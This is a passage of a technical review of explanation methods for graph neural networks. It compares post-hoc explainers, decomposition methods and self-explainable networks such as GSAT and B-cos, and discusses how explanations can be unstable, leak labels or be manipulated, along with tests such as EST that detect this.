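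Vu and Thai exclude such cases by assuming that some Bayesian network captures exactly the independences in the data. To make the result easier to read, they also let the user cap the number of variables and forbid arrows from the prediction to other variables. Their paper states all of this, but a user who sees only the finished network cannot tell whether the assumption held.

### One network for every graph

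PGExplainer scores each edge from the embeddings of its end nodes. If edges a and b in the two-edge example have identical surroundings, their end nodes have matching embeddings and both edges get the same score, so the explainer can't keep one and drop the other at random.

Sharing one network across graphs can therefore remove hindsight bias. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained such a network, called GraphMask, to identify which edges a GNN did not need. On the coloured stars, it found 100% of the edges the GNN needed, and 98.8% of the edges it marked as needed were correct. When they fitted a separate mask to each graph instead, they found 26.2% of the needed edges.

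A shared explainer network is biased towards what usually matters. If 99 of 100 mutagenic molecules owe their label to a nitro group and one owes it to something else, explaining the exception badly adds little to the network's training loss, even though an auditor may be most interested in that molecule.

Training an explainer for longer doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMExplainer* that an explainer's objective could keep improving while its agreement with the planted answers got worse. They attribute this to scarce data and add a language model that grades each candidate explanation from 0 to 1. Their method then mixes more random noise into candidates with lower grades.

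The proof that this works assumes accurate grades. But a language model trained on text about nitro groups may give them high grades even if the GNN learned something else. The grader may well make explanations more plausible, but it could also make them less faithful to the GNN.

### Masks that contain the answer

A trained explainer can also encode the predicted label in the mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examines methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses the features to reveal, and a predictor network, which guesses the label from those features alone. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on images of handwritten digits while revealing a single pixel per image.

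One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it revealed. It might reveal one particular pixel for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor had learned to infer the digit from that position, so it could ignore the pixel's value.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy under a size penalty whenever the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes. Images of handwritten digits have ten classes and hundreds of pixels, so there are more than enough pixels to encode the label.

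The same training can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts death. The selector can reveal the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without revealing the troponin result, because the choice of image already indicates that result. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to cases where only a feature's sign matters, and shows that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can still leak information.

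These proofs don't carry over directly to post-hoc GNN explainers. PGExplainer trains its edge-scoring network, but the target GNN stays fixed and can't learn to read a code. But the GNN may already respond to some irrelevant pattern that the explainer can exploit. For example, an explainer trained on the toy GNN that counts atoms could mark three arbitrary atoms in every non-mutagenic molecule and achieve a very low loss.

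The direct evidence from GNNs concerns self-explainable models, which train the explaining and predicting parts together. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these models can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but the paper reports that they can also emerge naturally. Most faithfulness scores can miss them. For post-hoc explainers of a fixed GNN, leakage remains a plausible risk that needs testing.

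Jethani and colleagues warn that a model retrained on an explainer's own masks can learn to read predictions encoded in them, so retraining is an unreliable way to test for such encoding. *GInX-Eval* could have this problem because it fine-tunes the GNN on graphs with parts removed according to the explanation. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains the evaluating model on randomly masked inputs, so the masks contain no encoded predictions for it to learn.

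### Randomising the model's weights

One way to test how much an explanation depends on the model is to replace the trained weights with random ones and run the explainer again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) applied this test to an image classifier. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced the same explanations no matter how much of the network was randomized.

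Wang and colleagues ran the test on GNNs. They ranked the edges of each graph by importance for a trained GNN and for an untrained one, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, ignoring its sign. A value near 1 means training made almost no difference to the explanation. The datasets were molecules, Reddit discussions and graphs of the objects in photographs.

| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
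|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.676 |
| PGExplainer | 0.278 | 0.123 | 0.831 |
| CXPlain | 0.327 | 0.696 | 0.266 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.597 | 0.829 | 0.588 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.248 | 0.465 | 0.309 |

PGM-Explainer needs little more than a GNN's inputs and outputs, yet on two of the three datasets its explanations depended least on what the GNN had learned. On Reddit, it ranked the edges in nearly the same order before and after the GNN was trained.

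Random explanations would also have a correlation near 0, so a low value is not necessarily good. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes this objection about image networks. GNNExplainer's 0.040 on Reddit is the best value in the table, but when Wang and colleagues kept only the 10% of edges it ranked highest, the GNN made its original prediction for 12.5% of the graphs. If the five classes were balanced, guessing would match the original prediction for about 20%.

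GNNExplainer's explanations on Reddit also barely depended on which class it had to explain, with a correlation of 0.945 between its rankings for different classes. If its output were pure noise, this correlation would be low too, unless the runs started from the same random mask. Whatever the cause, GNNExplainer got a near-perfect result on the randomisation test without producing good explanations.

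A high value can also be misleading. An untrained GNN still passes messages along the same edges, so an edge that carries many messages may matter in both the trained and untrained networks. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the high values on Visual Genome. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* adds that randomizing only the upper layers leaves much of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly the same.

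Control comparisons make the test easier to interpret. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting GNN five times, then used integrated gradients to explain the trained and random GNNs' forecasts for Hurricane Laura. The random GNNs' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained GNN's. The result was similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors.

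Integrated gradients gives the same answer every time for a given network, so this can't be due to noise. Lucatelli and colleagues also found that removing the inputs it ranked highest changed the forecasts more than removing inputs at random or in order of their size. This is good evidence that gradient explanations of a GNN can depend on what the GNN learned, but it comes from a single forecasting model and doesn't show the same for explainers that learn a mask.

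An even simpler control is an explanation that ignores the model. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) compared explainers with random baselines on nine real datasets. Randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as the edges the explainers chose, and sometimes more so. Either the explainers had found little of what the GNNs used, or the faithfulness score couldn't detect what they had found.

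### Changing the model or the explainer

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes that explanations for two different classifiers should differ on at least one input where both predict the same label. Otherwise, the explanations can't help tell the classifiers apart any better than the labels alone.

One model outputs 1 when a graph contains edge a or edge b, and another outputs 1 only when it contains a. On a graph with both edges, a alone is a smallest subgraph that preserves either model's output, so a mask that keeps only a can't distinguish the two models. Removing one edge at a time can, because removing a leaves the first model's output at 1 but changes the second's to 0.

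If an explainer's output changes when one real GNN is swapped for another, that is only weak evidence that the output depends on the model. *GNNX-Bench* found that changing the random seed usually altered GNNExplainer's output about as much as swapping the model did.

One can also hold the model fixed and change the explainer. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) did this for four kinds of model trained on the COMPAS data, including a neural network and a logistic regression. Explanation methods disagreed even about the logistic regression, which is simple enough to read directly, so the complexity of neural networks can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

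According to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), people faced with conflicting explanations have little evidence about which to trust. The paper proposes training models so that explainers agree more. This doesn't help someone auditing a finished GNN, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Gradients and single-edge removal agree perfectly on the two-edge model, but both give 0 to the only two edges that matter. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, as the two reasonable masks for the star motif showed.

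### The same prediction with a different explanation

Small changes to a graph can alter an explanation without altering the prediction. Li, Geisler and colleagues introduced GXAttack to find such changes in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2025). It targets PGExplainer, which they chose partly because an earlier study had found its explanations the most stable. Adding or removing a few edges drastically changed PGExplainer's explanations, and the same altered graphs also disrupted Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

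Li and colleagues conclude that users can't trust these explanations. They assume that a small change to the graph that preserves the prediction very probably preserves the model's reasons for it. But suppose a graph contains only edge a, and someone adds edge b. The two-edge model still outputs 1, while the score for removing a falls from 1 to 0. This change in the explanation is correct, because the model would now output 1 even without a.

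Some of the instability could therefore reflect real changes in how the GNN makes its predictions. The explanations changed so much that it seems unlikely all of the instability does, but showing this would require evidence that the GNN was still making its predictions in the same way. The attack also relies on full knowledge of the GNN and the explainer, so it measures the worst case. That may still matter to a bank whose customers can influence their own transaction records.

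In an early robustness study, *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023) changed the training labels instead of the graph. They trained GCNs and GINs on four datasets with varying shares of wrong labels. With 25% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by less than 8%, but GNNExplainer's Fid+ fell by 36% to 73%. They concluded that a GNN can be robust to label noise while its explanations are not.

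The lower Fid+ scores may come from the GNNs rather than the explainer. Zhong and colleagues point out that the GNNs trained on noisy labels still chose the right class but with less confidence, and Fid+ depends on that confidence. If removing the explanation always lowers the predicted probability to 0.50, Fid+ is 0.45 for a GNN that was 95% confident and 0.20 for one that was 70% confident, even if the explainer marks the same edges for both.

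The results at the other extreme support this account. On a synthetic dataset with two classes, a GIN trained on entirely wrong labels learned to predict the opposite class with confidence. Its accuracy was 0.5%, but Fid+ was back to 0.477, close to the 0.486 it had been with correct labels.

The explanations may also have been poor from the start. For that GIN with correct labels, Fid− was also 0.486, so keeping only the explanation lowered the probability as much as removing it did. The study is better evidence that fidelity scores track a GNN's confidence than that label noise ruins good explanations.

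### Stated assumptions and hidden effects

Explainers need assumptions. An explainer with no preference for small subgraphs could return the whole graph, and one with no limits on its surrogate could return another neural network. Vu and Thai describe a trade-off in choosing the surrogate, which has to be complex enough to approximate the GNN and simple enough for people to understand.

Stated assumptions can also be useful. A chemist who wants the smallest fragment that triggers a prediction should use a size penalty. An engineer who wants to know whether a prediction depends on any single edge should remove the edges one at a time. For the two-edge model, the right answer is then 0.

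The problem is effects that readers wouldn't expect even if they knew what question the explainer answers. Someone who asks for the smallest sufficient subgraph can expect it to leave out some of the evidence, but has no reason to expect that a random starting weight chose a over b, that six edges were too few to preserve the label, or that an untrained GNN would have received nearly the same explanation. These are faults in the explanation, and users can find them by changing the seed, checking whether the subgraph preserves the label, or randomising the GNN's weights.

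Rerunning the explainer from several starting points would reveal the tie between a and b, and the explanation could then say that either edge is enough. But in a coloured star where x outnumbers y, new runs would find different x edges and never the y edges, because keeping a y edge makes the prediction harder to preserve. The user has to ask a different question to find the y edges.

The distinction matters to people affected by a prediction. Suppose a bank's GNN blocks a payment for two reasons, each sufficient on its own, and the explainer returns only one. If the bank tells the customer that this was the smallest sufficient reason and that there may be others, the explanation is incomplete but accurate. If the bank presents it as the reason for the decision, the customer may fix that one problem and still have the next payment blocked.

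## Do model-specific explainers or self-explainable networks do better?

An explainer built for one architecture gives up generality but can work directly with the network's weights and layers. Developers who control the model can instead train a self-explainable GNN. Both approaches have beaten GNNExplainer in published tests. But most of those tests check whether an explanation matches an expected answer, and some self-explainable GNNs give explanations that are unrelated to how they make predictions.

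### Decomposing the prediction

Decomposition methods divide a prediction among the inputs by following the network's calculations. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) classes them as white-box methods, and some apply to only one network design. CAM, for example, requires a global average pooling layer followed by a fully connected layer, and works only for graph classification.

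*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores the walks along which information travels from node to node through the layers. A walk can show that two bonds mattered together, which separate edge scores can't. But the method needs different rules for different types of GNN, and the number of walks can be very large. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines a walk as having one node for the input and one for each layer, so a three-layer network on 30 atoms has up to 30^4 = 810,000 walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial instead of exponential time. *DEGREE* (2023) instead decomposes the forward pass, with a separate scheme for each common type of layer.

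GOAt is easier to follow by hand. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, start from the fact that a GNN mostly multiplies and adds. Once training has fixed the weights, one can expand an output into a sum of products of edges. With the six edges of their example numbered from 1 to 6, one output is

$$y = 10e_1e_2e_3 + 8e_1e_4e_5 + 11e_2e_4e_6,$$

where each e is 1 if that edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any edge from a product makes the whole product 0, so GOAt gives the three edges equal shares. Edge 1 gets 10/3 + 8/3 = 6, and edge 2 gets 10/3 + 11/3 = 7. The shares of all six edges add up to 29, which is the full output. The equal split also matches the Shapley values for these products, but GOAt computes it without running the GNN on any altered graphs.

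Activation functions complicate the expansion. ReLU, the one GOAt is designed for, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For each neuron, GOAt records the ratio of output to input, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and includes it as an extra factor in the products. Because the ratios aren't inputs, GOAt divides each ratio's share equally among the edges and nonzero features that could have affected the neuron.

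Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is an approximation, and it can account for much of the final score. In their three-layer GCN, the longest products contain three edges, one feature and four activation ratios. Half the value of each of these products therefore reaches the inputs through the equal split, regardless of which inputs switched the neurons on. The method guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output with and without its inputs, but they can do so even if the value is divided incorrectly among the inputs.

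Reading the weights fixes only part of the problem in the two-edge model. One can write "a or b" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where the ReLU term is 1 when neither edge is present and 0 when both are. GOAt credits the two edges equally for bringing that term to 0, so each gets 1/2, whereas a learned mask would have kept one edge and dropped the other by chance. But GOAt also gives each edge 1/2 when the network needs both, as in ReLU(a + b − 1), so a reader still can't tell from the scores whether one edge was enough.

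In tests on GCNs, GOAt had a higher Fid+ than the other explainers, including SubgraphX and DEGREE, at every explanation size, though Fid+ depends on running the GNN on graphs with edges missing. GOAt's explanations were also consistent. In BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset whose graphs each contain either a house or a five-node cycle, just three different explanations covered every graph in the house class.

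GOAt needs no training and gives the same answer every time, but deriving its formulas takes expert work. Lu and colleagues derived them for GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN, and acknowledge that other GNNs need their own. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that algorithms developed for LRP can also compute GOAt's scores, which may save some of this work.

Evidence from applications is thinner. In *SMUG-Explain*, Karystinaios, Foscarin and Widmer (2024) explained a GNN that finds cadences, the chord patterns that end musical phrases. They found that explainers that use the model's parameters worked better than black-box ones, but they published scores for only four gradient methods, so the scores don't show how large the advantage was. On a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency, integrated gradients scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on six pieces, while the other three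 methods never exceeded 0.47. They also warn that graph explainers tend to favour compact subgraphs, which may not suit music. In a Mozart sonata, the explanation for a cadence in bar 8 included the first chord of the piece, which may have helped the network identify the key.

### An explainer for graph kernel networks

Many general explainers can't handle the structure of graph kernel networks. These networks score how similar each node's neighbourhood is to each of a set of small graphs learned in training, called filters, for example by counting the walks the two have in common. The network adds up each filter's scores over all the nodes, and an ordinary neural network classifies the graph from the totals. PGExplainer doesn't work here because there are no messages to mask, and GNNExplainer can't be used on one of these networks, GKNN, because GKNN isn't fully differentiable.

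Proszewska and Siddharth designed SHAPExplainer for these networks. It first uses SHAP to divide the final prediction among the filters, then divides each filter's value among the nodes:

$$w_j = \sum_i \phi_i \frac{S_{ji}}{z_i}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of filter i, $S_{ji}$ is the similarity between that filter and the neighbourhood of node j, and $z_i$ is the filter's total similarity over all nodes. If a filter has a SHAP value of 0.6 and a total similarity of 10, a node whose neighbourhood has a similarity of 4 gets 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.24 from that filter.

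The table compares SHAPExplainer with general methods on two graph kernel networks. Accuracy is the overlap between the explanation's nodes and the expected ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Network and explainer | Accuracy, BA-2Motifs | Seconds | Accuracy, MUTAG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKNN, Shapley sampling | 0.20 | 23.26 | 0.54 | 8.15 |
| GKNN, SHAPExplainer | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
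| KerGNN, GNNExplainer | 0.26 | 2.32 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| KerGNN, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| KerGNN, Shapley sampling | 0.32 | 26.13 | 0.75 | 9.84 |
| KerGNN, SHAPExplainer | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

On GKNN, SHAPExplainer was far more accurate than the only general method tested, and over 100 times faster. On KerGNN, it was about as accurate as the best general methods but at least ten times faster than any of them. It lost this advantage on ProtGNN, a related network that compares parts of a graph with learned prototypes. For ProtGNN on BA-2Motifs, SHAPExplainer took 47 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for integrated gradients, and was only slightly more accurate (0.33 compared with 0.31).

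Integrated-gradients explanations of an ordinary GIN scored 0.50 on BA-2Motifs and 0.77 on MUTAG, nearly the same as those from GKNN's dedicated explainer. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that interpretable components don't guarantee good explanations. When they altered the learned filters, the explanations of individual predictions changed little, which suggests that the networks may not use the filters as intended.

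### GSAT and the information limit

A self-explainable GNN usually has two parts, an extractor that selects a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from it. Developers train them together, so the classifier learns to predict from subgraphs. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced GSAT, one of the most widely used designs, in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*.

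GSAT's extractor uses the representations of each edge's two end nodes to compute the probability of keeping that edge. In each round of training, the network samples which edges to keep using these probabilities, and the classifier predicts the label from the remaining graph. The extractor and the classifier share one GNN apart from their last layers.

Miao and colleagues don't penalise the size of the explanation. They limit how much information it carries about the input graph, by adding a penalty for each edge:

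$$\mathrm{cost}(p) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{0.7} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{0.3}.$$

The 0.7 is the default setting, which developers can change, and the 0.3 is 1 − 0.7. An edge with a probability of 0.7 has no penalty, an edge that the network always keeps has a penalty of 0.36, and one that it always drops has a penalty of 1.20. The probabilities of edges that don't help the prediction therefore move towards 0.7, and at that value an edge is left out of 30% of draws. If the classifier needs an edge every time, the improvement in its predictions can outweigh the 0.36 penalty. The edges with probabilities near 1 form the explanation.

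This avoids some of the bias that size limits introduce. The explanation can be large or small and can consist of separate pieces, such as two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule. But it doesn't contain everything the classifier had available, because an edge at 0.7 is outside the explanation and still reaches the classifier in most rounds of training.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the subgraph that determines the label optimizes GSAT's objective. The proof assumes that the label is an invertible function of that subgraph, apart from independent noise. Two different subgraphs then can't produce the same label, so the result doesn't cover a dataset in which either of two chemical groups makes a molecule mutagenic. The proof also doesn't show that the true subgraph is the only optimum.

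### The case against explaining a finished model

Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers are at a disadvantage because they can't change the model. They give three reasons:

- A GNN trained on whole graphs may not recognise the evidence in a subgraph, so its output can mislead the explainer's search. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its explanations were poor.
- An explainer that searches harder can overfit, by finding edges that happen to produce the right output. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations within 5 to 10 rounds of training, then got much worse as their loss kept falling. Without the expected answers, a user wouldn't know when to stop.
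- The results depend heavily on which trained GNN the explainer receives.

The first two reasons are faults in the explainer. Whether the third is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic would like the same explanation for every network, but an auditor wants to know only what one network does, so explanations may rightly differ between networks.

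In tests with a GIN, GSAT's explanations matched the expected ones much better than those of the post-hoc methods. On MUTAG, its area under the ROC curve was 0.996, while GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask scored 0.61 or 0.62. But on a dataset with a strong misleading pattern, GSAT only tied with PGExplainer at 0.72. Another self-explainable network, DIR, scored 0.32 on graphs of handwritten digits, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

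GSAT caused almost no loss of predictive accuracy in these tests. On the digits, accuracy was 96.2% with GSAT and 95.7% with the ordinary GIN. Miao and colleagues also used GSAT to fine-tune GNNs that others had already trained, which often improved the explanations and almost never hurt the predictions. GSAT can therefore be used on a finished model if the owner can train it further. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the explanations describe the new network and can't be used to audit the old one's decisions.

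### RAGE and the choice of model

Luong, Da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization*, credit post-hoc explainers with flexibility, since they make no assumption about the model or how developers trained it. That is too generous to GNNExplainer, which needs gradients, but it is the usual argument for generality. Luong and colleagues then name two limitations:

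- The explanations don't contain enough information for a user to reproduce the model's behaviour on new inputs.
- The model's developers trained it without considering explainability. Many settings of a network's weights can be about equally accurate, and perhaps only some of them are easy to explain.

The second point is the better argument for retraining, because a post-hoc explainer can only explain the network that training produced, even if an equally accurate and more explainable one exists.

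Their own method, RAGE, searches for such a network. Its explainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and the GNN receives only the weighted graph. An inner loop trains the GNN for a few steps on one part of the data. An outer loop then adjusts the explainer so that the trained GNN does well on another part. The two loops are meant to stop the edge weights from fitting quirks of a single training set, but they take longer than GSAT's training.

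Luong and colleagues tested RAGE on molecules with known answers, where the label depends on chemical groups called lactams and benzoyls. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

| Explainer | Lactam | Lactam without benzoyl | Lactam or benzoyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| GSAT | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| PGExplainer | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

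The self-explainable networks did best overall, but PGExplainer clearly beat GSAT on the last task. RAGE predicted slightly better than an ordinary GIN on all five real datasets, but GSAT did not always match the GIN. On Mutagenicity, GSAT's area under the curve for predictions was 82.6%, compared with 87.4% for the GIN.

Luong and colleagues tested the first limitation by training a new GNN on the explanations alone. Predictions were best with RAGE's explanations, followed by GSAT's, and poor with PGExplainer's and GNNExplainer's. But Jethani and colleagues warn about this kind of retraining, since a mask can encode the label. RAGE's guarantee has a similar gap. The classifier receives only the weighted graph, but the explainer computes the weights from the whole graph, so information about an unmarked edge can reach the classifier through the weights of the marked ones.

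### B-cos networks

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do without a separate extractor. They change the network's arithmetic so that each prediction is a sum of contributions from the input features. An ordinary neuron multiplies the input by its weights, and the result depends on the input's length and on how well its direction matches that of the weights. A B-cos unit penalises a poor match:

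$$f(x) = \|x\|\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c).$$

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights, which have length 1, and sgn(c) is its sign.

With weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the input has length 5 and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. An ordinary linear neuron outputs 5 × 0.6 = 3, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. Scaling the weights to (0.6, 0) gives the same result, since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. The B-cos unit is therefore a linear formula for this input, and the two features contribute 1.8 and 0.

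Stacking such units and summing neighbours' representations preserves this property, so the whole GNN becomes one linear formula for each input graph. Multiplying the formula's weights by the features gives a contribution map whose entries add up exactly to the output. A single forward and backward pass produces both the output and the map, with no mask to learn.

Groß and colleagues say that this establishes faithfulness by construction. The contributions are faithful in the sense that they are the terms of the sum the network computed, but they don't show what would happen if a feature changed. In the example, the second feature contributes 0, yet setting it to 0 would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining input (3, 0) points in the same direction as the weights. The contribution map misses this effect because the feature acts through the cosine.

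They compared a B-cos GIN with GSAT and with two post-hoc explainers applied to an ordinary GIN. The first number in each cell is the explanation's overlap with the expected nodes, and the second is the time per explanation. In the middle dataset, a molecule's label depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a carbon ring and where.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Di-halo-benzene | Handwritten digits |
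|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57, 291 ms | 0.36, 316 ms | 0.34, 327 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54, 61 ms | 0.83, 71 ms | 0.63, 78 ms |
| GSAT | 0.57, 0.4 ms | 0.48, 0.4 ms | 0.61, 0.7 ms |
| B-cos | 0.84, 0.6 ms | 0.96, 1.2 ms | 0.91, 0.9 ms |

B-cos matched the expected nodes best on all three datasets and produced explanations roughly 60 to 100 times faster than integrated gradients. But the matching scores measure plausibility and come from different networks, so part of the gap may reflect what each network learned. Groß and colleagues also couldn't reproduce GSAT's published predictive accuracy with their settings, so the comparison may be unfair to GSAT.

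The change in arithmetic can make predictions worse. With B-cos, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against lung cancer, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on molecules tested against HIV. GSAT's scores fell less, to 0.78 and 0.75. On the digits, B-cos improved the score from 0.86 to 0.93, although another table in the paper lists the ordinary GIN at about 0.90.

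The method works only with sum aggregation, which excludes GATs and GraphSAGE networks with mean aggregation. It also assigns contributions only to nodes and their features, so a chemist can't use it to find how much a particular bond contributed.

### Accurate networks with meaningless explanations

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual argument for extractors like GSAT's, that the explanation must be faithful because the classifier predicts from it, can fail completely. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already found limitations in several self-explainable networks and in the measures used to test them.

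Their example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, labeled by whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then marks the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier learns to predict the label from the marked node's color. The network then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

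L2X used the same trick when it encoded a digit in the position of a single pixel. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and four other self-explainable designs can achieve the best possible loss this way, assuming that every graph contains a suitable node for each class and that the extractor makes clear-cut choices. GSAT's information penalty even favours such codes. At the default setting, the penalty is 0.36 for marking one node and about 2.1 for marking six nodes that matter.

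They then trained networks to give irrelevant explanations of their choosing, such as punctuation marks in a sentence or background pixels in an image. This worked in nearly every case. On MUTAG, the manipulated GSAT was 79.6% accurate, compared with 80.6% for a normal one, and its explanations closely matched the chosen ones. A bank that controls its own training could hide its use of a customer's ethnicity in the same way.

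An auditor might use a faithfulness score to try to catch this. Azzolin and colleagues computed each score using 50 altered graphs per explanation and counted how often the result would have led an auditor to reject the explanation. All the explanations in the table come from manipulated GSAT networks, so a perfect test would reject 100%.

| Explanations rejected | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
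|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Fid+ | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Robust Fid− | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Sufficiency, swapping in another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is their own proposal. It keeps the explanation R and tries many different selections from the rest of the graph G, then reports the largest change in the prediction:

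$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

In the coloured graphs, a selection that keeps the violet node but drops most of the blue ones can leave red in the majority. The prediction then changes although the supposed explanation is still there, so the test rejects that explanation. Edge-based scores miss this because the network counts nodes and doesn't need the edges.

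Even EST detected only about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs with 50 attempts, and about 65% with more attempts. It can also reject a good explanation when an altered graph is too unusual for the network. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider deceiving users the greater risk. The test also cannot detect irrelevant edges added to an otherwise complete explanation.

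The networks also produced meaningless explanations without being manipulated. SMGNN, which penalises large explanations, was 98.9% accurate on the coloured graphs, yet EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, while GSAT did much better, with only 2% of its explanations rejected. On sentences, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because each was the entire graph. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned the networks to give small explanations, so these failures may be less common with weaker penalties.

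### Running a network on its own explanation

Another test is to feed the explanation back into the network. If the explanation contains the evidence the network used, the network should mark the same edges again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-explainable GNNs often mark different edges the second time.

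This happens because of message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its end nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours, so masking the graph changes the scores. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to score some edges as important or unimportant regardless of context, while the scores of the remaining edges depend mostly on context. In their tests, the expected edges stayed fairly stable, and the changes mostly affected irrelevant ones.

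The instability can be used to clean up explanations by reducing each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed between the two runs. If an edge scores 0.9 and then 0.4, the change is 0.5, and with a correction strength of 1 the new score is (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45. This improved agreement with the expected answers in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computation. Fidelity improved in some cases and got worse in others.

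The cleaned-up mask also differs from the one the classifier used to make its prediction. Tai and colleagues briefly retrain the classifier to adapt it to the new mask, which improves accuracy but changes the network again. A consistent explanation can still be meaningless. In the coloured example, a network that receives only the green node detects no blue majority and marks the green node again.

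The penalty on explanation size is hard to set. According to Tai and colleagues, earlier work found that developers who choose it by predictive accuracy alone tend to make it too weak, which leaves irrelevant edges in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues found that a strong penalty can produce codes. Developers therefore need to test the explanations as well as the accuracy when they set the penalty.

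### Which option suits which use

| Option | Access needed | Retraining the model | Effect on predictions | Cost per explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General post-hoc explainers | Queries, or gradients and embeddings | No | None | From one run to many thousands | Usually none of faithfulness |
| GOAt | Weights, activations and architecture | No | None | One calculation, no altered graphs | Scores add up to the change in output |
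| SHAPExplainer | Filters, similarity scores and classifier | No | None | Under 0.2 seconds on graph kernel networks | Scores add up to the output, apart from a constant |
| GSAT | Control of training | Yes, or fine-tuning | From no loss to about 5 points | One forward pass | None that unmarked parts are unused |
| RAGE | Control of training | Yes | Slight gain over GIN in its own tests | Low, after slow training | Classifier receives only the weighted graph |
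| B-cos | Control of training, sum aggregation | Yes | From a gain to a loss of 8 F1 points | One forward and one backward pass | Contributions add up exactly |

A user of a third party's model can apply only post-hoc methods. With access to the weights, the user can try gradients first, and GOAt if the model is one of the three architectures it covers. The bank that rents its fraud detector through a web interface can use only explainers that work from queries. If the provider supplies explanations from a self-explainable network, the bank shouldn't trust them without checking, but it can check them with EST, which needs only predictions on altered graphs.

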